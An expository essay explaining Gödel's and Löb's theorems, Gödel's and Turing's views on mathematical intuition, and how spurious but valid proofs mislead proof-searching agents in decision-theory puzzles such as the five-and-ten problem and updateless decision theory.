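# Mathematical intuition as a ground for trusting one's own reasoning, and whether it can be formalised

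## What can a formal system not say about its own proofs?

Mathematical intuition is the capacity to judge a mathematical statement or method correct without deriving that judgement in a formal system. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check step by step. Beccuti (2024), in *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition*, describes a large part of mathematics since Euclid as an effort to formalise more and rely less on intuition. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems that limit this effort. They concern what a formal system can prove about itself, and they make it puzzling how mathematicians can trust their own methods, as they do every day.

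The clearest example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A mathematician who thinks PA's axioms are true and its rules reliable also accepts that whatever PA proves is true. For any statement φ of arithmetic, the sentence "if PA proves φ, then φ" can be translated exactly into the language of PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* reports Martin Löb's 1955 result that PA proves this sentence only in the trivial case where it already proves φ. PA therefore does not prove that all its theorems are true, although they are and the mathematician believes so.

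A reasoner has self-trust if it accepts that whatever it concludes by its own methods is true, including conclusions it has not yet reached. The mathematician trusts PA in this way, but that trust did not come from a proof in PA. Seeing how much of it can be proved in PA, and how much cannot, requires looking at the theorems in some detail.

### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

The rules of a formal system generate theorems from its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the essential requirement that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step correctly applies a rule. An algorithm can then decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof. Deciding whether a statement *has* a proof is harder. A machine can run through all possible proofs in order and will find one if it exists,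 but otherwise it may search forever.

PA has a few axioms for the elementary operations. Zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and four equations define addition and multiplication (x + 0 = x, for instance). PA also has induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but it is routine to check whether a sentence is one of them. PA is weaker than ZFC, the usual axiom system of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive all of ordinary mathematics. The theorems below also hold for ZFC, but PA is the better example because hardly anyone doubts its axioms.

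Logicians want a formal system to be consistent and sound. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence of its language and is useless. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences.

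### Proofs as numbers

The language of PA has expressions only for numbers, so Gödel coded proofs as numbers in order to state things about them in PA. Each symbol is assigned a different number. A formula is a row of symbols, and one can turn the corresponding row of numbers into a single number by using them as exponents of successive primes. For example, the row 3, 1, 4 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factorising 15,000 gives the row back. A proof is a row of formulas, so the same method turns the formulas' numbers into a single number for the proof. Other codings would work equally well, provided one can pass mechanically from expression to number and back.

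"The number n codes a proof of the formula with code m" is now a mechanically decidable relation between two numbers. Every such relation has a formula of arithmetic that represents it, and we call the formula for this one Prf(x, y). If n codes a proof of φ, then PA proves Prf(n, φ) by calculation, where φ in the second place stands for the code of φ. If n does not code a proof of φ, then PA proves ¬Prf(n, φ), also by calculation.

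The provability predicate is defined from Prf as ∃x Prf(x, φ), abbreviated □φ, which means that at least one such number exists. This is a statement of arithmetic, though an enormously long one when written out in full, and it is true if and only if φ has a proof in PA. The notation is slightly misleading because □φ contains the code number of φ, not φ itself.

When PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because we can compute the proof's code n and PA proves Prf(n, φ). When PA does not prove φ, ¬□φ is true, but it is a claim about every natural number, so no finite calculation settles it.

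Consistency now has a formal statement, ¬□⊥, in which ⊥ stands for some fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. Soundness is more awkward. One would like to write "every provable sentence is true", and for that one needs a formula True(x) such that True(φ) is equivalent to φ for every sentence φ. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules this out. From such a formula one could construct a sentence L provably equivalent to "L is not true", and a contradiction would follow at once. So no single sentence of PA expresses the soundness of PA. What one can write down is an infinite list with one entry for each sentence φ:

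□φ → φ

Logicians call this list the reflection schema. Consistency is one entry in it, because taking φ to be ⊥ gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥.

### Gödel's two theorems

Both theorems rest on a construction known as the diagonal lemma. For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ A(D)

where A(D) attributes the property A to the code number of D. To build D, let sub(n) be the code of the formula that results when one takes the formula with code n and puts the numeral for n in place of its variable. Consider the formula A(sub(x)), and let k be its code. Now put k in for x. The result is the sentence A(sub(k)), and this is D, because sub(k) is by definition the code of precisely this sentence. People like to gloss D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns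 against leaning on the gloss, as the lemma delivers a provable equivalence between two sentences and no sameness of meaning.

Gödel took "x is not provable" for A(x). That gives a sentence G with

G ↔ ¬□G

as a theorem of PA. Suppose PA proves G. Then there is a proof, so PA also proves □G. But from G and the equivalence PA proves ¬□G, and PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Suppose instead that PA proves ¬G. Then by the equivalence it proves □G, that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, as has just come out, and PA proves of each number in turn that it does not. PA would be claiming that a number of a certain kind exists while ruling out every candidate. A sound system cannot do this, and so PA does not prove ¬G either.

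This is the first incompleteness theorem: any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has statements that it neither proves nor refutes. The argument just given for ¬G needs a bit more than consistency, but in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough. G is also true, because it is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of G, and no number does. The theorem is about derivability in one particular system. A statement without a proof in that system always has a proof in some other, if only because one can take it as an axiom, so it doesn't follow that there are truths nobody can prove.

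For the second theorem, look again at the first half of the argument. It shows that if PA is consistent, G has no proof in PA. The reasoning is elementary, so elementary that one can carry it out within PA, where it yields

¬□⊥ → ¬□G

and therefore, by the equivalence, ¬□⊥ → G. If PA proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would also prove G, which it does not if it is consistent. Hence a consistent system of this strength does not prove its own consistency. John von Neumann was in the audience in Königsberg in September 1930 when Gödel announced the first theorem, and he worked out the second for himself and wrote to Gödel about it that November.

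A proof in PA that PA is consistent would reassure nobody, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the lack of such a proof matters because it defeats David Hilbert's hope of proving strong systems such as ZFC consistent in a weak system that nobody doubted. If ZFC does not prove its own consistency, no part of ZFC proves it either. Consistency can still be proved by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction that runs along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. A reader who accepts Gentzen's proof must trust that form of induction, which PA does not supply.

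The second theorem also provides the promised example of a consistent system that is not sound. Suppose we add the axiom □⊥ to PA, which expresses that PA is inconsistent. The enlarged system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of ¬□⊥ in PA, which the theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, and the system even proves that a contradiction follows from its own axioms, although none does. Consistency therefore does not guarantee that a system's theorems are true, and a mathematician who trusts PA is trusting more than its consistency.

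### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H that is true if and only if it is provable. The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence, with H ↔ □H. Gödel's argument doesn't answer this, because H could be provable and true or unprovable and false without obvious absurdity. Löb settled the question three years later with a much more general theorem. Henkin anonymously refereed Löb's paper, and Löb credited the referee with the theorem's general form.

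Löb's proof uses only three facts about the provability predicate, now called the derivability conditions:

- D1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- D2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 is the observation made above, that one can compute the code of a proof and let PA check it. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can handle this operation on codes. D3 results from carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* takes about a dozen pages of tedious work. D1 and D3 are easy to confuse, but D1 is a fact about PA that we establish from outside PA, while D3 is itself a theorem of PA. The conditions do not allow a step from □φ back to φ.

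The derivability conditions are needed because a formula can pick out the provable sentences and still fail them. Rosser defined a sentence as provable if it has a proof and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, this definition covers the same sentences as the ordinary one. Yet PA proves its own "consistency" when one expresses it in Rosser's way. So whether PA can prove its consistency depends on how one expresses provability, and the derivability conditions describe the natural way to do so.

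Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Suppose S is true. Then, as S states, if S is true, the moon is made of cheese. Since we supposed that S is true, the moon is made of cheese. We have now shown that if S is true, the moon is made of cheese. This is what S states, so S is true without the supposition, and the moon is made of cheese. The paradox does not arise in PA, because PA has no formula for truth. PA does have a formula for provability, and Löb's proof uses "provable" in place of "true". The paradox also needs a step from "S is true" to what S states. PA has no general step of that kind for provability, but the theorem's hypothesis supplies one for the single sentence φ, which is enough for the proof.

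Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA, given the hypothesis in line 8.

1. S ↔ (□S → φ). (The diagonal lemma, with "if x is provable, then φ" for A(x).)
2. S → (□S → φ). (Half of line 1.)
3. □(S → (□S → φ)). (Line 2 and D1.)
4. □S → □(□S → φ). (Line 3 and D2.)
5. □S → (□□S → □φ). (Line 4 and D2 again.)
6. □S → □□S. (D3.)
7. □S → □φ. (Lines 5 and 6.)
8. □φ → φ. (The hypothesis.)
9. □S → φ. (Lines 7 and 8.)
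10. S. (Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.)
11. □S. (Line 10 and D1.)
12. φ. (Lines 9 and 11.)

The first seven lines hold for any φ, true or false, and show that a proof of S would yield a proof of φ. The argument passes from "φ has a proof" to φ only at line 8, and the rest follows from there in four steps.

PA proves □H → H because this is half of the equivalence that defines H. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves H, which answers Henkin's question.

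The sentence 3 × 5 = 35 is false, and PA refutes it by proving that 3 × 5 is 15 and that 15 is not 35. Mathematicians readily accept the reflection instance "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35". But if PA proved this instance, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 3 × 5 = 35, and PA would be inconsistent. So a consistent PA does not prove it. Since PA refutes 3 × 5 = 35, the instance is equivalent in PA to the statement that PA does not prove 3 × 5 = 35. That statement is equivalent in PA to the claim that PA is consistent, because PA could derive any contradiction from a proof of 3 × 5 = 35, and could derive 3 × 5 = 35 from any contradiction.

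If PA is consistent, it cannot prove of any sentence that the sentence has no proof in PA. If PA proved ¬□φ for some sentence φ, it could also prove that not everything is provable, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open. A mathematician who has no idea whether it is true can still accept that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves it, it is true. This is a very weak commitment, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove that conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

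If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA proves by calculation that it is one. A proof of the conjecture in PA would then make PA inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so PA needs only the assumption of its own consistency to infer the conjecture from the fact that PA proves it. The argument does not carry over to the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, because checking a single number could not refute it. A mathematician's confidence in a PA proof of that conjecture draws on the soundness of PA.

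Finally, let φ be ⊥. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is the consistency statement, it follows that if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent, which is the second incompleteness theorem. The second theorem also implies Löb's theorem. Suppose PA does not prove φ. Then PA with ¬φ as an extra axiom is consistent, so by the second theorem this enlarged system does not prove its own consistency. The enlarged system is consistent exactly when PA does not prove φ, so PA does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, which is the contrapositive of □φ → φ. For readers who find the twelve lines opaque, this is perhaps the better explanation of why Löb's theorem holds.

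### One proof at a time

PA can rely on its own proofs, and most of the confusion about Löb's theorem comes from missing this. Suppose somebody produces a proof of Goldbach's conjecture in PA, a million lines long, with code n. PA proves that n codes a proof of the conjecture, since checking this is a calculation. PA also proves the conjecture itself, by that same proof, so no further principle of trust is needed.

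This works for every number and every sentence. For each particular n and φ, PA proves

Prf(n, φ) → φ

for the following reason. Either n does code a proof of φ, in which case PA proves φ and with it the conditional. Or n does not, in which case PA proves ¬Prf(n, φ), and again the conditional follows. What PA does not prove, unless it proves φ anyway, is the general statement that for *every* x, if x codes a proof of φ, then φ. And this general statement is nothing other than □φ → φ.

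The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the formula "x does not code a proof of ⊥". If PA is consistent, it proves this formula for each particular number, but it does not prove that the formula holds for all x, because that would be a proof of PA's own consistency.

PA even proves that every one of these instances is provable. Within PA, the argument for any number n has two cases. If n does not code a proof of ⊥, a calculation will show it, so "n does not code a proof of ⊥" has a proof. If n does code a proof of ⊥, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that sentence. Anyone who trusts PA would conclude that no n codes a proof of ⊥, and so that PA is consistent. But that conclusion relies on a step from provable to true, which PA does not contain.

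The structures that satisfy PA's axioms help show why PA can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. The natural numbers satisfy the axioms, but so do other structures that contain all the natural numbers and further elements larger than all of them. Whatever PA proves holds in all these structures. Because PA does not prove its own consistency, at least one of them contains an element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". This element is not a natural number, and no one could write down the "proof" it codes. A mathematician dismisses it because they have the ordinary numbers in mind, but the axioms do not rule it out.

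So the gap is narrow, since it concerns the proofs that nobody has yet produced, taken as a whole. It makes no difference to a reasoner that only checks finished proofs, but it matters to one that must decide in advance whether to rely on the results its methods will produce. Mathematicians do this whenever they use a theorem whose proof they have not read.

### Asserting soundness from outside

Asserting a system's soundness does not make the system inconsistent, although people sometimes summarise Löb's theorem that way. Let PA′ be the system that has all the axioms of PA and every sentence □φ → φ, where □ still means provability in PA. If PA is sound, each of the new axioms is true, so PA′ is sound and hence consistent. PA′ proves that PA is consistent, it proves Gödel's sentence G, and it proves that if PA proves 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35. This is compatible with Löb's theorem, which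 implies that a consistent system cannot prove the whole reflection schema for *its own* provability predicate. The provability predicate of PA′ is a new one, □′, which also covers proofs from the new axioms, and PA′ cannot prove the reflection schema for □′, just as PA could not prove it for □.

If a system proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in that same system, then by Löb's theorem it proves every φ and is inconsistent. A single added axiom can cause the same problem. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a system T whose axioms are those of PA plus the statement that T is consistent. T proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, even though PA is consistent. The harmless axiom "PA is consistent" differs from the one added here only in which system it refers to.

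Whoever accepts PA thus has good reason to accept PA′. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes a parallel argument for ZFC. Someone who perceives that ZFC is sound may add its consistency as an axiom, and may then repeat the step because the enlarged system must also be sound. Alan Turing studied such sequences of ever stronger systems in the 1930s. The textbook also quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel held that nobody who claims to perceive with mathematical certainty that all the axioms and rules of a definite system are correct can consistently claim that they contain all of mathematics. Whoever perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so has, in Gödel's words, "a mathematical insight not derivable from his axioms."

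Gödel's remark is conditional. If someone perceives that the axioms are correct, that person knows something that cannot be proved from the axioms. The theorem does not establish that anyone perceives this, and mathematicians might have felt just as confident if PA had been inconsistent all along. The remark also does not by itself settle whether a machine could have the same insight, which has long been disputed.

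### Gödel and Turing on what is missing

Gödel thought that the perception was real. His argument starts from the opposite view, which had a following between the wars. Euclid's axioms had once counted as evident truths. According to the encyclopedia article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the rise of non-Euclidean geometry led many modern thinkers to suppose that mathematicians work out the consequences of axioms and have no professional interest in what the axioms are true of. Rudolf Carnap and Hans Hahn, philosophers of the Vienna Circle, went further and held, as Gödel reported it, that mathematics consists of conventions about the use of symbols and has no content.

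Beccuti sets out Gödel's reply, from an unpublished paper of about 1953. If mathematics is mere convention, the only legitimate reason to prefer one set of conventions to another is that it does not lead to contradiction, so the conventionalist needs to know that the chosen rules are consistent. By the second theorem, this knowledge has to come from outside the rules. The consistency proofs that one can actually give use abstract notions, such as that of an infinite set, which the conventionalist wanted to explain away. Gödel concluded that mathematics has a content of its own, and that one can rationally accept its axioms only by either perceiving directly that they are true or judging them by their success, like a hypothesis in physics.

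This is a strong argument against the view that mathematics needs nothing but rules. It is weaker as an argument for perception, because success, the second ground Gödel himself listed, would also answer the conventionalist. He argued for perception separately, in a 1964 paper on Cantor's continuum problem (a question about the sizes of infinite sets). He wrote that although the objects of set theory are remote from the senses, we have "something like a perception" of them, as shown by the fact that the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". He saw no reason to trust this faculty less than eyesight. The paradoxes of early set theory, which showed that some natural-looking assumptions about sets contradict each other, troubled him no more than optical illusions trouble a physicist. For Gödel, then, intuition is a faculty akin to sense perception but distinct from it, and its objects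 are abstract. The comparison with eyesight does not explain how such objects could affect us, given that on his own account they do not belong to the physical world.

In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing divided mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgements "which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity consists of arranging propositions, or drawing figures, so well that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. For example, a mathematician uses intuition to see that one line of a proof follows from the line before, and ingenuity to find an order of lines that makes every step that easy.

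A formal system changes how much a proof relies on intuition and how much on ingenuity. Every use of its rules is intuitively valid, so one judges the rules once instead of judging each step. Ingenuity is then the skill of choosing which permitted step to take next. But a machine can list all the system's proofs one after another, and anyone who wants a proof of a given theorem need only wait for it to appear. As Turing put it, patience replaces ingenuity. No ingenuity is needed in principle, although the wait would be hopelessly long in practice.

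Intuition does not disappear in the same way. Turing noted that before Gödel, some people thought a finite number of rules could replace all the intuitive judgements of mathematics. The incompleteness theorems ended that expectation. Somebody still has to judge that the axioms of PA are true. Anyone who has made that judgement may find it natural to judge also that everything PA proves is true, but no search through PA's proofs, however long, will find this second judgement among them.

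Beccuti gives intuition a second role, perceiving whether a statement has a proof at all, on the ground that no machine can decide this for every statement. Turing proved that limit on machines, but it does not follow that people can overcome it.

Both accounts fit the same gap, but Gödel's assumes more. His definition involves a realm of abstract objects and a way of perceiving them. Turing's requires only the absence of conscious reasoning, so a judgement that meets it could come from training, habit or the senses. Beccuti reads Turing's later remarks as pointing towards the senses, but grants that they do not decide the matter. Such a judgement could also be mistaken. Hahn distrusted intuition because logic had repeatedly shown that what mathematicians had found intuitively certain was false.

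## Why do people reject some formally valid proofs?

A mathematician who trusts PA accepts more than PA proves. Yet people also check some formally valid proofs, find no fault in them, and still refuse to be guided by them. The clearest examples come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. In these examples, agents know their own program and choose by proving theorems about the consequences of their actions. A formally valid proof about such an agent's choice is spurious if it holds only because the agent acts on it, or if it gives a wrong account of what another choice would have led to.

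### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where only the money matters. The program takes the five, even though its reasoning is logically valid and the ten is obviously the better choice.

The program has the source code of both itself and its surroundings. Let A be the bill it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The surroundings are as simple as possible: U is 10 if A is 10, and U is 5 if A is 5. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

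(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect the search to fail, since the ten pays more.

Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)", and suppose that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the five. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes 5 and gets 5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take 10, and in formal logic an implication with a false "if" part is true. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses only the two programs, and the agent's formal system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the five dollars. More search time does not help,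 because the error appears exactly when the search is long enough.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges the step from "P has a proof" to "the agent takes the five". If the agent acts on the first proof it finds that ranks the two bills, it might find a proof in favour of the ten first, and it cannot rule this out without assuming that its own system is consistent. An agent that looks only for a proof of P avoids this problem, but its designer has in effect decided that it will never take the ten.

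The challenge is correct for an agent that treats both bills alike, but not for the program above. That program takes the five if it finds any proof that favours the five and takes the ten only by default, so no contrary proof can interrupt it. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this asymmetry is a slight cheat. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that an agent without the asymmetry also fails, provided it has enough information about the order of its own search, for instance that a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0", if there is one, comes before any proof that the ten pays some other amount. The problem therefore affects only particular designs of proof-searching agent.

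### cousin_it's agent

cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gives an example in which the order of the agent's own search plays no part. (The name is a pseudonym, and UDT is a decision theory that comes up below.) In this example the agent does not search at all. A separate program finds a proof, and the agent only checks it. There are three programs and one sentence:

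- U, the world, returns 5 if A returns 1, and otherwise returns 10.
- A, the agent, receives a proof. If the proof is valid and its conclusion has the form "(A = a → U = u) and (A ≠ a → U ≤ u)", then A returns the action a. If not, A decides in some other way, which does not matter here.
- Q, the proof searcher, goes through all possible proofs in order and passes on the first one that proves the sentence X.
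- X is the sentence "(A = 1 → U = 5) and (A ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5)".

A's test seems sensible. It requires a proof that the action brings a certain amount and that no alternative brings more.

In these sentences, A stands for the agent's output when it receives whatever Q supplies. cousin_it first tried letting the proof refer to the agent's output on that very proof, but this fails because no proof is long enough to contain itself along with anything else. Referring to the program that generates the proof avoids the problem. X then mentions Q, while Q searches for a proof of X. Quining, the programmer's counterpart of the diagonal lemma, makes this mutual reference possible.

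The argument has seven steps.

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q goes through all proofs, so it reaches one and passes it to A.
2. The proof is valid and its conclusion has the required form, with 1 for a and 5 for u. So A returns 1.
3. Since A returns 1, U returns 5.
4. The first half of X is now true because both of its parts are true. The second half is true because its "if" part, A ≠ 1, is false.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if X has a proof, then X is true. They rely only on the code of the three programs, so the formal system proves □X → X.
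6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
7. Q therefore does find a proof, A returns 1, and the agent gets 5 where any other action would have brought 10.

By changing X, one can use a valid proof to make the agent take any action, not just action 1. cousin_it concludes that it is not enough for an agent's source of mathematical arguments to supply only valid ones. Vladimir Nesov, a fellow contributor, commented that the danger arises because Q ignores ordinary proofs about the choice and accepts only the kind it is looking for, and A acts on whatever Q delivers.

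### What exactly a person rejects

X is true. The agent does return 1 and get 5, and every step of the proof is valid. So someone who says that the agent should have ignored the proof cannot mean that X is false.

The agent uses X for the wrong purpose. It needs to know what would happen if it returned something other than 1. That requires a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not in fact return. The second half of X looks like such a claim, but it is an ordinary implication that is true only because A returns 1. The code of U shows that any other output would have led to 10.

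The formal system also has access to that code, and it proves "A ≠ 1 → U = 10" as well. This does not contradict X. If A ≠ 1 implies both that U is 10 and that U is at most 5, it follows only that A returns 1, which is correct. Both implications are theorems, and nothing in the logic marks the one about 10 as the better guide to what would happen if A did not return 1, but a person recognises it immediately. Someone who rejects a spurious proof therefore still accepts the theorem, but declines to use it to judge what would happen if A returned something else.

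### A rejection that depends on trusting PA

In cousin_it's example, one can see the mistake just by reading the code of U. The mistake takes more work to see in a later example, which arose from a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, who wanted to tell genuine logical counterfactuals from spurious ones. Roughly, he proposed that ψ would really follow from φ if PA has a short proof of φ → ψ and either no proof of φ → ¬ψ or only a much longer one.

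*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world with two actions. Action 2 yields a utility of 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. No real program could run these checks, since they range over infinitely many proofs, but PA can express them and prove statements about them.

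PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The proof, slightly shortened, runs as follows. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise the payment would be 0. The agent takes action 1 only when its search succeeds, so PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10". PA can verify a successful search, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1. Hence PA proves that the agent gets 10. The world pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove about itself, PA is then inconsistent. This contradicts the consistency derived above, so an agent that takes action 1 gets 0.

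PA does not prove that action 1 yields something other than 0. If PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own consistency. So by Garrabrant's criterion, action 1 would really yield 0. If PA is sound, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

Most people would say that action 1 would have paid 10, because the world pays 10 if PA is consistent and they believe that it is. A reasoner that had only PA's theorems to go on would have a proof that action 1 pays 0 and no reason to discount it. In this case, the self-trust that leads people to believe PA's theorems also leads them to accept PA's consistency, which PA does not prove, and to discount the proof that action 1 pays 0.

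Self-trust is only part of the explanation, however. Suppose we add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. The larger system proves "A = 1 → U = 10" directly from the description of the world, and it keeps the old theorem "A = 1 → U = 0". Together these imply that the agent does not take action 1, so both implications are true for the trivial reason that their "if" part is false. Trusting PA lets us derive the answer 10, but we must still judge that action 1 would have brought 10 rather than 0, just as with cousin_it's agent.

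The post defends that judgement by pointing to a flaw in how the proof reasons. The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that the search must have succeeded, since that is what would have caused the action. The logic is sound, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. When people ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, they normally keep the past as it was and change only what comes after. Statisticians can do this precisely with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which. They cut the links between the supposed event and its causes, then trace only its effects. No one has a satisfactory equivalent for logical facts, and it is unclear what it would mean to change a program's output and leave the rest of mathematics alone.

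### "Mathematical intuition" as a missing component

One decision theory sets this problem aside by assuming that the agent already has the judgement it needs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed what is now called updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent regards itself as a program and the world as one or more programs that may run it. For each output it could return, it predicts how those programs would behave, and it chooses the output with the best results. It cannot work out every consequence of its choice, so it has to form beliefs about mathematical facts it has not proved. Dai called this an open problem and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the beliefs.

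McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the proposal out formally. The mathematical intuition is a function M. Given an input X, a possible output Y and a possible history E of the world programs, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would occur if the agent returned Y on receiving X. If V(E) is the value of the history E, the agent chooses the Y for which

Σ M(X, Y, E) × V(E)

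is largest, where the sum runs over all histories. The formal definition requires only that M's probabilities are not negative and that they add up to 1 for each choice of X and Y. How M arrives at them is no part of the theory.

In one of Dai's own examples, the formula stays fixed and M alone determines the agent's decision. The agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a coin. On heads, the agent can hand over the $100 but gets nothing in return. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor has worked out that it would have paid on heads. If M treats the prediction as certain to match the choice, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100, so it pays. If M treats the prediction as unaffected by the choice, paying only loses the agent $100 half of the time, so it refuses.

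This led to a dispute about whether one may choose M to suit the problem. In the game under dispute, two copies of an agent receive different inputs, each answers "left" or "right", and they win only if their answers differ. One participant gave an M with which the agent wins. A critic called this cheating because the participant had decided what the agent should do and then described the decision as the output of the agent's mathematical intuition. The same method could be used to "prove" that the agent makes the worst possible choice.

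The reply was that one can narrow down M without knowing the right answer. M should predict with certainty what will happen, and it should correctly predict both what the agent actually gets and what would happen if somebody intervened to change a single one of the agent's answers. For this game, exactly two functions meet all three conditions. With one, the first copy goes left and the second goes right, and with the other they do the reverse. The copies win in both cases.

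This answer is better than it may look, since none of the conditions mentions winning. But the critic pointed out that nothing decides between the two functions, so there is no reason for M to assign certainty to either. On this view, a mathematical intuition should be a general method for estimating what programs will do, and we should have to run it to discover its results. The third condition is also a problem because it assumes we already know what it means to change an agent's answer and keep everything else fixed, which a theory of logical counterfactuals was meant to explain. Even the defender doubted that the conditions would work for other games. On balance the critic was right, because choosing M to fit the wanted answer records somebody's intuition about a case without explaining how they arrived at it.

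### Can a simple rule filter out spurious proofs?

If people can recognise spurious proofs, perhaps a rule can too, such as preferring the shortest proof. This rule works in the original five-and-ten problem, where it takes only a few lines to show that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. But cousin_it showed that it can easily fail. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. Any ordinary proof that the better action is better must then work through that calculation. The spurious proof doesn't need to include the calculation, which is in a branch of the program that the agent never reaches, so it stays about as short as before. cousin_it adds that if the calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice on the basis of a spurious proof. Good results alone therefore do not show that an agent reasons well about its alternatives.

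The consistency example leads to the same conclusion when the agent searches only proofs of at most n steps. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits in n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent's search to the end and showing that the agent does not take action 1. But no proof that action 1 yields 10 fits within the limit, because the agent would find it and take action 1. So the answer people accept needs a longer proof than the one they reject. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an improved version of Garrabrant's conjecture, but that version had a counterexample too. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof length to give definite answers about impossible situations, but it had to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of assignment,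 and its answers need not be the ones people find right.

Under another rule, from Nesov, the agent starts by checking whether its system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once, before considering any consequences. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. If the system is sound, it never proves that the agent won't take an action, because the agent would then take it and make the conclusion false. This protects the agent in the five-and-ten problem. The code of the world gives a proof that taking the ten pays 10. Combined with this, a proof that taking the ten pays 0 would prove that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent would then take it.

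Benson-Tilsen proved that, in one simple model, only methods with the same effect as playing chicken are guaranteed to work. The agent has an oracle that tells it whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, it goes through a list of possible payments and records the first one that PA proves would result. This is always either the true payment or the first on the list. If PA proves a false payment as well as the true one, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the action. Every payment on the list is then provable, so the agent records the first. To guarantee the best choice whatever the true payments are, the list for every action must start with the highest possible payment. The effect is the same as playing chicken because, if PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest payment for it and so favour taking it.

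Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule, and the rule does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

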